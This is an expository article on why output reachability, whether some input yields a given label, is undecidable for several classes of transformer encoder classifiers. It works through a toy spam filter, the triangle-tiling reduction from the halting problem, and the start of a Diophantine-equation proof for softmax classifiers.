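# Output reachability for transformer classifiers: why it is undecidable and what that means for verification

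## The question and the background it needs

Given a classifier and one of its labels, output reachability is the problem of deciding whether any input makes the classifier return that label. Such an input is called a witness. The problem belongs to verification, the branch of computer science that tries to prove statements about how a program or neural network behaves on every possible input, whereas testing covers only a sample.

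Suppose a spam filter is built on a transformer, the neural-network design behind most current language models. The filter reads a message of any length and returns "spam" or "not spam". Its owner has a list of keywords and wants to know whether any message contains a listed keyword but is still labeled "not spam". Testing a million messages may reveal one, but if it doesn't, infinitely many messages remain untested. The owner would prefer an algorithm that takes the filter's weights and correctly answers yes or no for any filter of the same design. For several precisely defined classes of transformers, no such algorithm exists.

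The first proof of this, in *Transformer Encoder Satisfiability* (2024), concerned only whether a transformer accepts some input. Sälzer, Alsmann and Lange chose that question because practical ones contain it. For example, an engineer may need to verify that a model accepts an input only if a value from a set V immediately follows every key from a set K, which means showing that the model accepts no input that breaks this rule. An analyst may want to explain how a spam filter works by finding the smallest set of spam indicators that forces a rejection. For each candidate set, the analyst has to find out whether the filter accepts some message containing all the indicators in it. An algorithm for these richer tasks would also answer the simpler question, so if no algorithm can answer that question, none can solve these tasks either.

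### What an encoder classifier computes

An encoder classifier is a transformer that assigns a label to its input and generates no text. The input is a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) from a finite vocabulary, and each position in the sequence has a vector of numbers. The classifier processes the whole sequence through a fixed number of layers, each of which updates every vector. It then computes the label from the final vector at one position.

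A toy spam filter shows the steps. Its vocabulary has two tokens, *hello* and *prize*, and *prize* is the listed keyword. The message is "hello hello prize".

The embedding turns tokens into vectors. The token *hello* becomes (1, 0, 0, 0), and *prize* becomes (0, 1, 0, 0). The last two coordinates start at zero and will hold later results. Most models also encode the token's position in the vector. *The Counting Power of Transformers* (Sälzer, Köcher and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which the token at position n gets an extra coordinate 1/n, so the same letter has different vectors at positions 1 and 3. The toy filter has no such positional encoding, so its output does not depend on the order of the tokens before the last one.

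The next component is an attention head, which lets a position collect information from other positions. Three linear maps compute a query, a key and a value from each vector. Position i's score for position j is the dot product of i's query and j's key. (Deployed models also divide by the square root of the key's dimension, which is 1 here.) A normalisation function turns the scores into weights that add up to 1, and a pooling step multiplies each value by its weight and adds the results. In the toy filter, the query is 1 for both tokens, the key is 2 for *hello* and 1 for *prize*, and the value copies the first two coordinates into the last two. The last position's scores for the three positions are therefore (2, 2, 1). Softmax, the usual normalisation, turns these into the weights (0.42, 0.42, 0.16), and pooling yields (0, 0, 0.845, 0.155), so roughly 84% of the attention goes to *hello*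 and 16% to *prize*.

The residual connection then adds the position's earlier vector to this result:

(0, 1, 0, 0) + (0, 0, 0.845, 0.155) = (0, 1, 0.845, 0.155).

This addition preserves a record of the token at the last position, so the next computation has both that record and the weighted average of the message.

That next computation is a feedforward network, which works on each position separately. It combines linear maps with the ReLU function, max(0, x), which replaces negative numbers by zero. Write the four coordinates as x₁ to x₄. The toy network computes

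v = max(0, x₃ − x₄ − ½x₂),

which is the weight on *hello*, minus the weight on *prize*, minus a penalty of one half if the last token is the keyword. For this message v = max(0, 0.845 − 0.155 − 0.5) = 0.19. The output rule returns "not spam" if v at the last position is above 0, so the filter lets the message through. "Hello hello prize" is a witness, and the owner's question about this particular filter has the answer yes.

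A real model has many layers, each with many heads. Later layers collect from the vectors at earlier positions, so those vectors matter too. The model usually also has another residual connection around the feedforward network, and layer normalisation, which rescales each vector to a set mean and spread. The survey *What Formal Languages Can Transformers Express?* (Strobl, Merrill and colleagues, 2023) notes that some analyses leave out the normalisation for simplicity. It also notes that papers differ in the mask they use and in where the classifier takes its label. In a causally masked model, a position attends only to itself and earlier positions (some papers exclude the position itself), while an unmasked model attends in both directions. In most papers the classifier takes its label from the last position, but in some it uses a special symbol at the front, following classifiers based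 on the language model BERT.

### Four ways to turn scores into weights

Most theorems about transformers depend on the normalisation function. Softmax attention gives position j a weight proportional to the exponential of its score:

$$w_j = \frac{e^{s_j}}{e^{s_1} + \dots + e^{s_n}}.$$

Average-hard attention divides the weight equally among all positions with the highest score and gives the others nothing. Unique-hard attention copies a single highest-scoring position, and a fixed rule picks the leftmost or the rightmost in case of a tie. Uniform attention ignores the scores and gives every visible position the same weight. Applied to the scores (2, 2, 1) of the toy filter, with everything else in the filter unchanged, they give:

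| Attention | Weights | v | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax | (0.42, 0.42, 0.16) | 0.19 | not spam |
| Average-hard | (½, ½, 0) | 0.5 | not spam |
| Unique-hard, leftmost | (1, 0, 0) | 0.5 | not spam |
| Unique-hard, rightmost | (0, 1, 0) | 0.5 | not spam |
| Uniform | (⅓, ⅓, ⅓) | 0 | spam |

Under uniform attention, the difference between the two shares is ⅓, which is less than the penalty of ½. But the filter still has a witness, "prize hello hello". Its last token is harmless, so no penalty applies and v is ⅓.

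Deployed models use softmax, but theorists often work with average-hard attention because its weights are simple fractions. Strobl and colleagues report an argument that it approximates fairly well how trained transformers behave. *Transformers in Uniform TC$^0$* (2024) defines average-hard attention as the limit of softmax when all scores are divided by a temperature that goes to zero. At a temperature of 0.1, the scores (2, 2, 1) become (20, 20, 10), and the weight of the third position drops from 0.16 to about 0.00002. The weight stays above zero at any positive temperature, so softmax can only approximate ignoring a position, which average-hard attention can do completely. Softmax can also give several positions unequal positive weights, which average-hard attention cannot. Because of these differences, *Counting Like Transformers* (2024) warns against carrying a result about one over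 to the other. In 2025, Sälzer, Köcher and colleagues still called it a major open problem whether softmax transformers can recognise everything that average-hard ones can.

Uniform attention avoids the problem. If the query and key maps send every vector to zero, all scores are equal, and softmax and average-hard attention both give each of the n positions weight 1/n. A theorem proved using only uniform attention therefore holds for both.

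Unique-hard attention is weaker because it returns the value at a single position, so it loses the information about proportions that an average carries, such as the ⅔ and ⅓ that uniform attention finds in the toy message. *Unique Hard Attention* (2025) reviews a result showing that no transformer with leftmost unique-hard attention can recognise the bit strings in which more than half of the bits are 1, even with unlimited precision.

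The original papers use these names inconsistently. Strobl and colleagues found that "hard attention" can refer to either the leftmost or the averaging version, and that the averaging version is also called "saturated attention". The "hardmax" of Sälzer, Alsmann and Lange is average-hard attention.

### The question, stated exactly

Let Σ be a finite vocabulary and 𝒯 a class of encoder classifiers, such as all those with average-hard attention and rational weights. Output reachability for 𝒯 is the following problem.

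*Given:* a classifier T from 𝒯 and a label c.
*Question:* is there a non-empty sequence w of tokens from Σ with T(w) = c?

We only need to study classifiers with two labels, accept and reject. A classifier with many labels computes a score for each label and returns the label with the highest score (Bollig, *Verification of Neural Networks*, lecture notes, 2026). To ask about a label c, we can replace the output with a single number, c's score minus the highest of the other scores, and accept if it is positive (with a convention for ties). A small ReLU network can compute this number, since max(x, y) = max(0, x − y) + y. The new classifier accepts some input exactly when the old one returns c on some input.

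The owner's keyword condition can be expressed in the same form. A head with uniform attention can compute the fraction of the message made up of listed keywords, which is above zero exactly when the message contains at least one. If the final network takes the smaller of that fraction and v, the result is positive only for messages that contain a keyword and pass the filter.

Papers define acceptance differently. Sälzer, Alsmann and Lange require the output to equal 1, Sälzer, Köcher and colleagues require it to exceed 0, and Strobl and colleagues convert it to a probability and require at least ½. The difference doesn't matter here, because all three conditions accept the same inputs when a classifier's output is always 0 or 1. Sälzer, Alsmann and Lange also note that all their results would hold with any rational threshold. The problem has several names too. Sälzer, Alsmann and Lange call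 it satisfiability, while others call the set of inputs a classifier accepts its language and ask whether that language is empty. It is empty exactly when the answer to output reachability is "no".

All the difficulty comes from allowing the sequence w to have any length. If the length is limited, there are finitely many inputs, and an algorithm can in principle try them all. A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens and a limit of 128,000 tokens allow more than 10^600,000 messages, which is too many to try in practice. Real systems do have a limit, but Strobl and colleagues defend studying unlimited length because the practical limit keeps growing and some theoretical findings about unlimited length show up at modest lengths. For example, transformers should in theory have trouble telling whether a string contains an even number of 1s, and in experiments they failed to learn this for strings of 2 to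 50 symbols.

### Decidable, semi-decidable, undecidable

A decision problem is a family of yes-or-no questions, called instances. An instance of output reachability consists of a label and a finite description of one classifier, including its weights. A problem is decidable if some algorithm halts on every instance with the correct answer, and undecidable otherwise. The formal definition, as in *Frustration-freeness is decidable but unprovable* (2026), replaces "algorithm" with a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer program.

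The classic undecidable problem is the halting problem, the problem of deciding whether a given program eventually stops on a given input. Poonen's survey *Undecidable problems* (2012) sketches Alan Turing's proof. The proof numbers all programs, so that a program can take another program's number, or its own, as input. If an algorithm could decide the halting problem, a programmer could use it to write a program H that halts on input x exactly when program number x does not halt on input x. When run on its own number, H would halt if and only if it did not halt. This is a contradiction, so no such algorithm exists.

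A problem is semi-decidable if some procedure halts with "yes" on exactly the instances whose answer is yes. On the others, it may run forever. The halting problem is semi-decidable because a procedure can run the program and answer "yes" if it stops. "Recognisable", "recursively enumerable" and "listable" mean the same thing as "semi-decidable".

Output reachability is semi-decidable in the same way. An algorithm can go through all messages in order of length, run the classifier on each, and stop at the first witness. With the toy vocabulary, there are two messages of length 1, four of length 2, eight of length 3, and so on. If a witness exists, the search reaches it after finitely many steps. Softmax produces irrational numbers, which a computer can only approximate, but if an output is truly above 0, a fine enough approximation will confirm it. If no witness exists, the search never ends,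 and the failures so far never prove anything about longer messages.

The difficulty is therefore only in confirming the answer "no". If a second procedure could confirm every true "no", an algorithm could decide the problem by alternating single steps of the two procedures until one of them stopped. So when output reachability is undecidable for a class of classifiers, no procedure can confirm every true statement of the form "no input makes this classifier return this label". Safety checks usually need to confirm a statement of this form.

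Hilbert's tenth problem has the same structure. It asks whether a polynomial equation with integer coefficients has a solution in integers. Checking a proposed solution takes only multiplication and addition. For x² − 2y² = 1, a search soon finds x = 3, y = 2. For x² − 2y² = 3, a search would go on forever, because a short argument about remainders on division by 8 shows that the equation has no integer solutions. Similar arguments settle many other equations, but the problem is undecidable, so no single algorithm settles all of them.

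Most new undecidability proofs use a reduction, which is an algorithm that turns each instance of a problem already known to be undecidable into an instance of the new problem with the same answer. For transformers, the reduction takes, for example, a polynomial equation and writes out the weights of a classifier that accepts some input if and only if the equation has a solution. An algorithm for output reachability would then also solve Hilbert's tenth problem, which no algorithm can do. Translating classifiers into equations instead would show only that output reachability is no harder than deciding whether equations have solutions. Poonen traces every undecidable problem in the survey back to the halting problem through chains of reductions.

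For decidable problems the remaining issue is cost, and complexity theory sorts them by the time or memory that an algorithm needs as the instance grows. Three classes matter for transformers:

- NP contains the problems whose "yes" answers have a certificate that an algorithm can check in polynomial time, that is, within a fixed power of the instance's size.
- NEXPTIME allows certificates of exponential length, and exponential time to check them.
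- EXPSPACE contains the problems that an algorithm can solve with an exponential amount of memory, however long it takes.

A problem is hard for a class if every problem in the class reduces to it efficiently, and complete for the class if it is also in the class. For output reachability, the natural certificate is a witness, so the problem's complexity depends largely on how long the shortest witness can be.

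### What undecidability means for a single classifier

The theorems show that no single method works for every classifier in an infinite class. They don't show that nobody can ever know whether a given spam filter lets a keyword through. Only a problem with infinitely many instances can be undecidable, and a single classifier is one instance. Its answer is either yes or no, so a program that just prints "yes" or one that just prints "no" must be correct. The question about this filter is therefore decidable in the technical sense, even if nobody knows which program is right. The same is true of any finite collection of classifiers. The physics paper *Projected Entangled Pair States* (2018) spells out the argument for three instances: there are eight possible lists of answers, one of them is right, and a program that contains the right list decides the problem.

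A fixed answer need not have a proof, however. Poonen explains how this follows from undecidability. Suppose a program can list a system's axioms, and the system proves only true statements about the instances of some undecidable problem. If the axioms settled every instance, a program could decide any given one by generating theorems until the answer appeared. No such program can exist, so the axioms leave some instances unsettled, in fact infinitely many. It follows that some classifiers accept no input although the standard axioms of mathematics cannot prove it, provided those axioms prove no falsehoods about classifiers. The answer in such a case must be "no", because a "yes" could be proved by running the classifier on an input it accepts. The theorems give no reason to think that a filter trained on real email is among these cases, but they do not exclude it.

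### Why the halting problem and Rice's theorem do not settle the matter

An encoder classifier always halts, because it has a fixed number of layers and each head only compares every position with every other. The halting problem is therefore trivial for encoder classifiers. Sälzer, Alsmann and Lange assume that a run takes time polynomial in the size of the classifier and the length of the input. The obstacle in output reachability is the search through infinitely many inputs, each of which takes a short time to check.

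Unlike encoder classifiers, transformers that generate text repeatedly append a token and read the longer sequence, stopping only when they produce an end symbol. In Bollig's definition, the output of such a model is undefined if the end symbol never comes. With unlimited generation and sufficiently precise arithmetic, these models can simulate any Turing machine, so the halting problem reduces directly to questions about them. Sälzer, Alsmann and Lange exclude these models because almost everything one might want to verify about them is easily seen to be undecidable. By contrast, *Transformers in Uniform TC$^0$* shows that, under suitable assumptions about precision, a single encoder classifier can compute only functions in a low complexity class, that of circuits with a fixed number of layers whose gates can count their inputs.

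Rice's theorem does not show that output reachability is undecidable for encoder classifiers. The theorem says that every non-trivial property of what a program computes is undecidable, where "non-trivial" means that some programs have the property and others lack it. "Accepts at least one input" is such a property of programs, but the theorem is about all programs, including those that run forever, and its proof depends on them. To reduce the halting problem to a property, the proof builds a program that first runs an arbitrary program p and then behaves like a program that has the property. If p never stops, the second step never happens. An encoder classifier cannot carry out the first step, because it has no way to run an arbitrary p for as long as p takes.

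The general statement is false for encoder classifiers. The property "accepts the one-word message *hello*" is a counterexample. Some classifiers have it and others don't, it depends only on what the classifier computes, and running the classifier once on that message decides it. Matos (2016), in *Primitive recursive functions versus partial recursive functions*, notes that the statement also fails for primitive recursive functions, a large family of functions whose programs always halt. Hoyrup (2015), in *A Rice-like theorem for primitive recursive functions*, gives a different characterisation of the decidable properties for families of this kind.

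So each class of classifiers needs its own proof, and the answers differ. Sälzer, Alsmann and Lange found that output reachability is undecidable for one class with average-hard attention, even when the number of bits in the arithmetic grows only logarithmically with the input length. It is decidable when the number of bits is fixed. Since a classifier cannot carry out an unbounded computation, an undecidability proof has to put that computation in the input, the only place without a size limit.

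## Undecidability by checking a written-out computation

No algorithm can predict in general whether a Turing machine will halt, but a written record of a run that did halt is easy to check. It is enough to compare each line with the next and confirm that the last line shows the machine halted. The first undecidability proof for encoder classifiers turns a machine M into a classifier that does this checking and accepts an input only if it is a complete and correct record of M's run. Such a record exists, and serves as a witness, exactly when M halts. An algorithm for output reachability would therefore solve the halting problem.

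Sälzer, Alsmann and Lange (2024) worked this out in detail in *The Computational Complexity of Formal Reasoning for Encoder-Only Transformers*. The ICLR 2025 version is titled *Transformer Encoder Satisfiability*. The first reduction in the proof turns the machine into a puzzle with square tiles, and the second turns the puzzle into a classifier. The tiles help because the puzzle's rules concern only neighbouring tiles, and an attention head can find a neighbour.

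### A tiling problem on a triangle

Hao Wang introduced tiling problems in 1961. A tiling problem has a finite list of tile types, an unlimited supply of each, and rules for which types may be adjacent. Wang asked whether tiles from a given list can cover the infinite plane. The proof needs a version with a finite region because a witness has to be a finite sequence. The region it uses is a triangle in which row r has cells in columns 0 to r.

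An instance of the problem consists of a finite set of tile types, a start tile, a final tile, a list H of the pairs that may stand side by side (left, right) and a list V of the pairs that may stand one above the other (upper, lower). The question is whether there is a number k such that tiles can fill rows 0 to k under four conditions:

- The start tile is in the top cell, (0, 0).
- The final tile is in the last cell of the last row, (k, k).
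- Every pair of horizontal neighbours is in H.
- Every pair of vertical neighbours is in V.

The instance does not fix k, so the player can make the triangle as large as needed. The condition on the final tile also matters. *Guarded Fragments Meet Dynamic Logic* (2025) points out that the standard formulation needs a small correction when the region is finite, because otherwise a single-cell triangle is always a solution.

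Take five tile types s, a, b, c and f, with s as the start tile and f as the final tile. Let H contain (a, b), (a, c) and (c, f), and let V contain (s, a), (a, a) and (b, c). This instance has exactly one solution:

| | Column 0 | Column 1 | Column 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Row 0 | s | | |
| Row 1 | a | b | |
| Row 2 | a | c | f |

The rules determine every tile. Only a can go below s. To the right of that a, the player can choose b or c. Neither is the final tile, so the triangle needs another row. V allows nothing below c, so the player must choose b. Row 2 must then start with a and c, and only f can follow c. The triangle cannot have another row because row 2 contains c.

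A person can work out whether a solution exists for five tile types, but no algorithm can decide this for every set of tiles, because the tiles can encode the run of any Turing machine.

### Why the run of a Turing machine fits

A Turing machine has a tape divided into cells, a head positioned at one cell, and a finite set of states. In each step the machine reads the symbol under the head, writes a symbol, moves the head by at most one cell and updates its state. Its configuration is the tape contents, the head's position and the state. *The convenience of tilings* (van Emde Boas, 1997) writes successive configurations as the rows of a table, with one column per tape cell. To check that the table shows a legal run, it is enough to check small neighbourhoods, since a cell's next content depends only on that cell and the cells beside it.

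The triangle has room for this table if the machine starts on a blank tape with its head at cell 0, the leftmost cell. The head can reach at most one new cell per step, so after r steps it is at one of the cells 0 to r and everything further right is still blank. Row r therefore needs only r + 1 cells. Suppose a machine in state A reads a blank, writes 1, moves right and enters state B. In state B it reads a blank, writes 1, moves left and halts. Its run is:

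| | Cell 0 | Cell 1 | Cell 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | blank, head in state A | | |
| After 1 step | 1 | blank, head in state B | |
| After 2 steps | 1, head halted | 1 | blank |

A tile that recorded only one tape cell would hold too little information for the vertical rule. In the example, cell 0 contains a plain 1 after the first step and a 1 with the head after the second. The change comes from the head in cell 1, which a tile for cell 0 alone would not record. Sälzer, Alsmann and Lange therefore record three neighbouring tape cells in each tile. The tile in column j records cells j − 1, j and j + 1, with an edge marker in place of the missing cell left of cell 0. The horizontal rule requires neighbouring tiles to agree on the two cells they share. The vertical rule requires the middle cell of the lower tile to be what the machine's program produces from the upper tile's three cells.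 The example machine has two symbols and three states (including the halted one), so a tape cell has eight possible contents and the tile set needs at most 9 × 8 × 8 = 576 triples, apart from some extra marks.

The marks are for the borders of the triangle. The last cell of each row has no tile above it to determine its content, so the last tile of each row is marked. Because everything to the right of that tile is blank, its vertical rule can also determine the cell that the next row adds. The added cell is blank, and the head may have just moved onto it.

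The halted head can be anywhere in its row, but the puzzle requires a particular tile in the last corner. One way to connect the two is to add a closing row built from three kinds of tile, called *left*, *here* and *right*. The tile *here* may stand only below the halted head. Every tile to its left must be *left* and every tile to its right must be *right*, and the rules forbid *right* in column 0. If the required corner tile is *right*, the closing row must contain *here*, so the machine must have halted in the row above. For the example machine, the closing row is *here, right, right, right*, and the triangle has ten tiles. A run of 1,000 steps would need 502,503 tiles.

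If the machine halts, a solution exists. If it doesn't, the rules force each row to be the machine's next configuration, so no closing row can follow and no triangle ends in the final tile. The triangle problem is therefore undecidable.

Van Emde Boas instead uses tiles with coloured edges that must match. One kind of tile copies a tape symbol to the next row, another receives the head from the side, and a third carries out an instruction. In this design, two head-receiving tiles can stand next to each other and create a pair of "phantom heads" out of nothing. Van Emde Boas prevents this by letting the machine enter each state from one direction only. Tiles with three cells avoid this problem because a head can appear in a row only if the previous row has one in the same or an adjacent position.

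Sälzer, Alsmann and Lange cite van Emde Boas and adapt the argument to the triangle in an appendix. *Guarded Fragments Meet Dynamic Logic* reports finding no definitive reference for the finite triangle problem and sketches another reduction, from Minsky machines, which are simple programs with a few counters. This reduction also uses one row per configuration, and the positions of special tiles in the row encode the counter values.

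Which machines give the answer "yes" also depends on whether the region is finite. The lecture notes *Wang Tiles* (2006) explain that in the finite problem, a machine's tiles have a solution exactly when the machine halts. In the infinite problem, they have one when the machine never halts, because its table goes on forever. The finite problem is semi-decidable, like output reachability. The infinite problem would have been the wrong one to start from, because no finite input could display a solution.

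### Writing the triangle as one sequence

A classifier reads a sequence, so the proof writes the rows one after another. The tiling with five tile types becomes the word s a b a c f. The classifier's vocabulary is the set of tile types, so each tile is one token.

With positions numbered from 0, the rows start at the triangular numbers 0, 1, 3, 6, 10, 15 and so on. Row r starts at position S_r = 0 + 1 + … + r, and the cell in row r and column c is at position S_r + c. The position number alone therefore determines the row and column. In a rectangle, the width would depend on the run, so the classifier would have to determine the width and check that all rows share it.

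For every position, the classifier must now work out which cell of the triangle the position represents and compare that cell's tile with the neighbouring ones. Sälzer, Alsmann and Lange allow the classifier the following components.

The embedding of tile number k at position i contains a flag that is 1 at position 0 and 0 elsewhere, a constant 1, the position i, the sum S_i and the tile number k. At position 7, for example, it is (0, 1, 7, 28, k). The sum 28 is the position where row 7 starts, and is unrelated to the row that contains position 7. The early positions thus serve as a table of row starts for the rest of the word. Position 3 holds S₃ = 6, the start of row 3.

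Attention scores are dot products of queries and keys, as usual, but each one then passes through a small ReLU network. Pérez, Marinković and Barceló (2019), in *On the Turing Completeness of Modern Neural Network Architectures*, had already applied a non-linear function to the dot product in this way. They also used average-hard attention, which turns the scores into weights in this proof. Their model simulated a Turing machine by generating outputs one at a time, so the input didn't need to contain a record of the run.

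A ReLU feedforward network follows the attention step and, as in the toy filter, can also use the position's earlier vector. The whole classifier has four layers.

### Layers 1 and 2: finding the row and column

In layer 1, position i gives position j the score

$$-\max(0,\ S_j - i).$$

The dot product gives S_j − i, and the ReLU network turns this into a score that is 0 if row j starts at or before position i, and negative otherwise. If position i is in row r, exactly the positions 0, 1, …, r have the top score, and average-hard attention gives each of them the weight 1/(r + 1). The head averages the first-position flag over these positions. Only one of them has the flag, so the result is 1/(r + 1).

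Layer 2 turns this fraction into the row number. Its score for position j is

$$-\left|\frac{j+1}{r+1} - 1\right|,$$

which is 0 at j = r and negative everywhere else. All the attention goes to position r, and the head copies the two numbers stored there, r and S_r. The feedforward network then subtracts S_r from the position's own number i to get the column.

Take position 7. Its scores for the first six positions are:

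| Position j | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Row start S_j | 0 | 1 | 3 | 6 | 10 | 15 |
| Layer 1 score | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | −3 | −8 |
| Layer 1 weight | ¼ | ¼ | ¼ | ¼ | 0 | 0 |
| Layer 2 score | −¾ | −½ | −¼ | 0 | −¼ | −½ |
| Layer 2 weight | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

Four triangular numbers (0, 1, 3 and 6) are at most 7, so layer 1 averages the flag over four positions and gets ¼. Layer 2 uses this fraction to select position 3, which holds the numbers 3 and 6. Position 7 is therefore in row 3, and its column is 7 − 6 = 1.

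A feedforward network could not do this without attention. A ReLU network computes a function made of finitely many straight pieces, so the function is eventually a single straight line, whereas the row number grows roughly like the square root of 2i. A ReLU network also cannot compute r from 1/(r + 1), because its output is bounded for inputs between 0 and 1, while r can be arbitrarily large. In both layers, attention avoids the limit by comparing a computed number with the whole list of positions.

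The arithmetic works without adjustment when positions are numbered from 0, as in the paper's definition of the embedding. In the appendix with the full proofs, numbering starts at 1, which puts the first token in row 1 instead of row 0. This slip does not affect the theorem.

### Layer 3: looking up the neighbours

Layer 3 has three heads, and all of them work in the same way. From a position's vector, a linear map computes an address a, the number of the position to look up. The score for position j is minus the distance to that address:

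$$-|a - j|.$$

The head attends only to the position nearest the address and copies its tile number and position number. For position i in row r, the addresses are i − 1 for the predecessor, i + 1 for the successor and i + r + 1 for the cell below. Row r has r + 1 cells, so moving forward r + 1 places leads to the same column of the next row. For example, position 7 is in column 1 of row 3, and the cell below it is at 7 + 3 + 1 = 11. Row 4 starts at position 10, so position 11 is also in column 1.

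Some addresses lie outside the word. Position 0 has no predecessor, the last position has no successor, and the cells of the last row have nothing below them. In each case the head returns the nearest existing position, so the address −1 returns position 0. The feedforward network can detect this because the position number it receives differs from the address.

The network then runs four tests at every position:

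- If the position has no predecessor, its tile must be the start tile.
- If it has no successor, its tile must be the final tile, and its column number must equal its row number, so that the last row is complete.
- If its column number is smaller than its row number, its tile and the successor's tile must form a pair in H.
- If a cell below exists, its tile and the tile below must form a pair in V.

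Each test yields 0 if the position passes and 1 if it fails. (The first-position flag would identify the start as well, so the predecessor head is a convenience.)

All the numbers in these tests are integers, which makes them easy for a ReLU network. For integers x and y, min(1, |x − y|) is 0 if they are equal and 1 otherwise, and the network can build absolute values and minimums from max(0, x). To test a pair of tiles, the network combines the two tile numbers into one code and compares it with the codes of the allowed pairs. In the example with five tile types, number the types s, a, b, c, f from 1 to 5 and give the pair (k, k′) the code 6k + k′. The pairs in V then have the codes 8, 14 and 22, and the test for a pair with code p is

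$$\min(1,\ |p-8|,\ |p-14|,\ |p-22|).$$

The allowed pair (b, c) has code 22 and yields 0, while the forbidden pair (b, b) has code 21 and yields 1. To handle the "if" part of a test, let u be 1 when the condition applies and 0 otherwise, and let v be the result of the comparison. Then max(0, u + v − 1) is 1 only if the condition applies and the comparison fails.

The network adds the four results, so after layer 3 each position holds the number of rules it violates. Only the classifier's vocabulary and this network depend on the tile set, so the attention heads are the same for every Turing machine.

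### Layer 4: one verdict for the whole word

Layer 4 uses uniform attention to average the violations over all positions. No violation is negative, so the average is 0 exactly when every position passes every test. The classifier outputs max(0, 1 − x), where x is the average, and accepts if the output is 1. Every position computes the same average, so any position can supply the label.

The word s a b a c f is the one solution of the example. If the fifth token changes from c to b, the result is s a b a b f:

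| Position | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Row, column | 0, 0 | 1, 0 | 1, 1 | 2, 0 | 2, 1 | 2, 2 |
| Address of the cell below | 1 | 3 | 4 | none | none | none |
| Valid word | s | a | b | a | c | f |
| Violations | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Invalid word | s | a | b | a | b | f |
| Violations | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

For the valid word, the average is 0 and the output is 1, so the classifier accepts. In the invalid word, the b at position 2 has another b below it, which V does not allow. The b at position 4 has f to its right, which H does not allow. The pair (a, b) at positions 3 and 4 is allowed. The average is 2/6 = ⅓ and the output is ⅔, so the classifier rejects.

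A word can also fail because of its length. Removing the last token from the valid word leaves s a b a c, which ends at row 2, column 1. The row is incomplete and the last tile is not f, so position 4 fails both parts of the end-of-word test.

In a long word, a single error has very little effect on the average. One wrong pair among a million positions gives an output of 0.999999, which the classifier must still distinguish from 1. This is one reason the number of bits has to grow with the input length, though logarithmic growth is enough.

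The classifier accepts exactly the words that spell out a solution of the tiling problem, and a solution exists exactly when the machine halts. An algorithm can compute the tile set from the machine's program, and the weights from the tile set, without knowing whether the machine halts. This reduction proves Theorem 1 of Sälzer, Alsmann and Lange, which states that output reachability is undecidable for classifiers built from these components. Four layers with at most three heads each are enough. The number of layers does not have to grow with the number of steps the machine takes, because the record can be any length and all positions check their own parts of it at the same time.

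### What the theorem assumes

The embedding is the least realistic component. It gives each position two exact numbers that grow without limit, one of them with the square of the position. The original transformer encodes positions with sines and cosines, which stay between −1 and 1. Strobl and colleagues list i, i/n, 1/i and 1/i², where n is the input length, as alternatives used in theoretical papers. This proof uses the row starts S_i because they let layer 1 compare a position with the shape of the triangle.

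The ReLU network inside the score is also unusual, since attention in deployed models has none. Much of the proof doesn't need it. For the address lookup, the plain dot product of the query (2a + 1, −2) and the key (j, S_j) is also largest at j = a, because it equals a² − (a − j)². With a = 11, it gives 120, 121 and 120 for positions 10, 11 and 12. Layer 1 relies on the network to give all rows that have already started exactly the same score.

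The heads for the successor and the cell below attend to later positions, so the construction as it stands is for classifiers without a causal mask. With a causal mask, a position could instead check the cell above it, at address i − r.

Average-hard attention is harder to replace, because softmax leaves some weight on positions with lower scores, which makes the row calculation wrong. For example, position 9 is the last cell of row 3, so in layer 1 position 4 has a score of only −1. Softmax still gives position 4 more than a third of the weight of each of the top four positions, which lowers the average of the flag from 0.25 to about 0.229.

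Multiplying the layer 1 scores by a large constant would make this error small, because the scores of the unwanted positions are always at most −1. In layer 2, any fixed constant would help in early rows but fail in later ones, because the best score exceeds the next best by only 1/(r + 1), which shrinks as the rows get longer. In row 99 the gap is 0.01, so softmax without scaling gives the correct position only 1% more weight than its neighbours.

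This shows that softmax breaks this construction, but a different one might still work. Sälzer, Alsmann and Lange left open whether output reachability is also undecidable with softmax attention. In 2025, Sälzer, Köcher and colleagues proved that it is undecidable for softmax classifiers with two layers and no positional information.

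## Undecidability by arithmetic on token counts

A classifier with no positional information and no mask gives every rearrangement of a message the same label, so only the number of times each token occurs can affect the result. Such a classifier cannot check a written record of a computation. Sälzer, Köcher and colleagues proved in *The Counting Power of Transformers* that output reachability is undecidable even for these classifiers. Their proof needs only two layers with one head each and uniform attention, while the tiling proof needed four layers, up to three heads and two unbounded numbers in the encoding of each position.

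A witness in the new proof represents a solution to an equation. A message with three a's and two b's stands for x = 3 and y = 2, and the classifier checks whether these numbers satisfy a polynomial equation written into its weights. It accepts some message exactly when the equation has a solution.

### Equations that no algorithm can decide

Hilbert's tenth problem concerns Diophantine equations, such as x² − 2y² = 1. David Hilbert posed it in 1900, and by 1970 the combined work of Martin Davis, Hilary Putnam, Julia Robinson and Yuri Matiyasevich had shown that it is undecidable.

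Their result, often called the MRDP theorem, states that every semi-decidable set of natural numbers (0, 1, 2 and so on) is Diophantine. *A Formal Proof of Complexity Bounds on Diophantine Equations* (2025) describes this as a deep relation between number theory and computability theory. A set S of natural numbers is Diophantine if there is a polynomial P such that a number m belongs to S exactly when P(m, x₁, …, x_k) = 0 has a solution in natural numbers. For example, the composite numbers are Diophantine because m is composite exactly when m − (u + 2)(v + 2) = 0 has a solution. For m = 15, u = 1 and v = 3 is a solution, and for m = 7 there is none. The converse, that every Diophantine set is semi-decidable, is easy to prove because a program can try all values of the unknowns one after another.

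The set of numbers m for which program m halts on input m is semi-decidable. By the theorem, there is a single polynomial P such that P(m, x₁, …, x_k) = 0 has a solution exactly when m is in this set. An algorithm that decides whether any given Diophantine equation has a solution would therefore solve the halting problem. Poonen derives the negative answer to Hilbert's question in the same way, from a set that is semi-decidable but undecidable.

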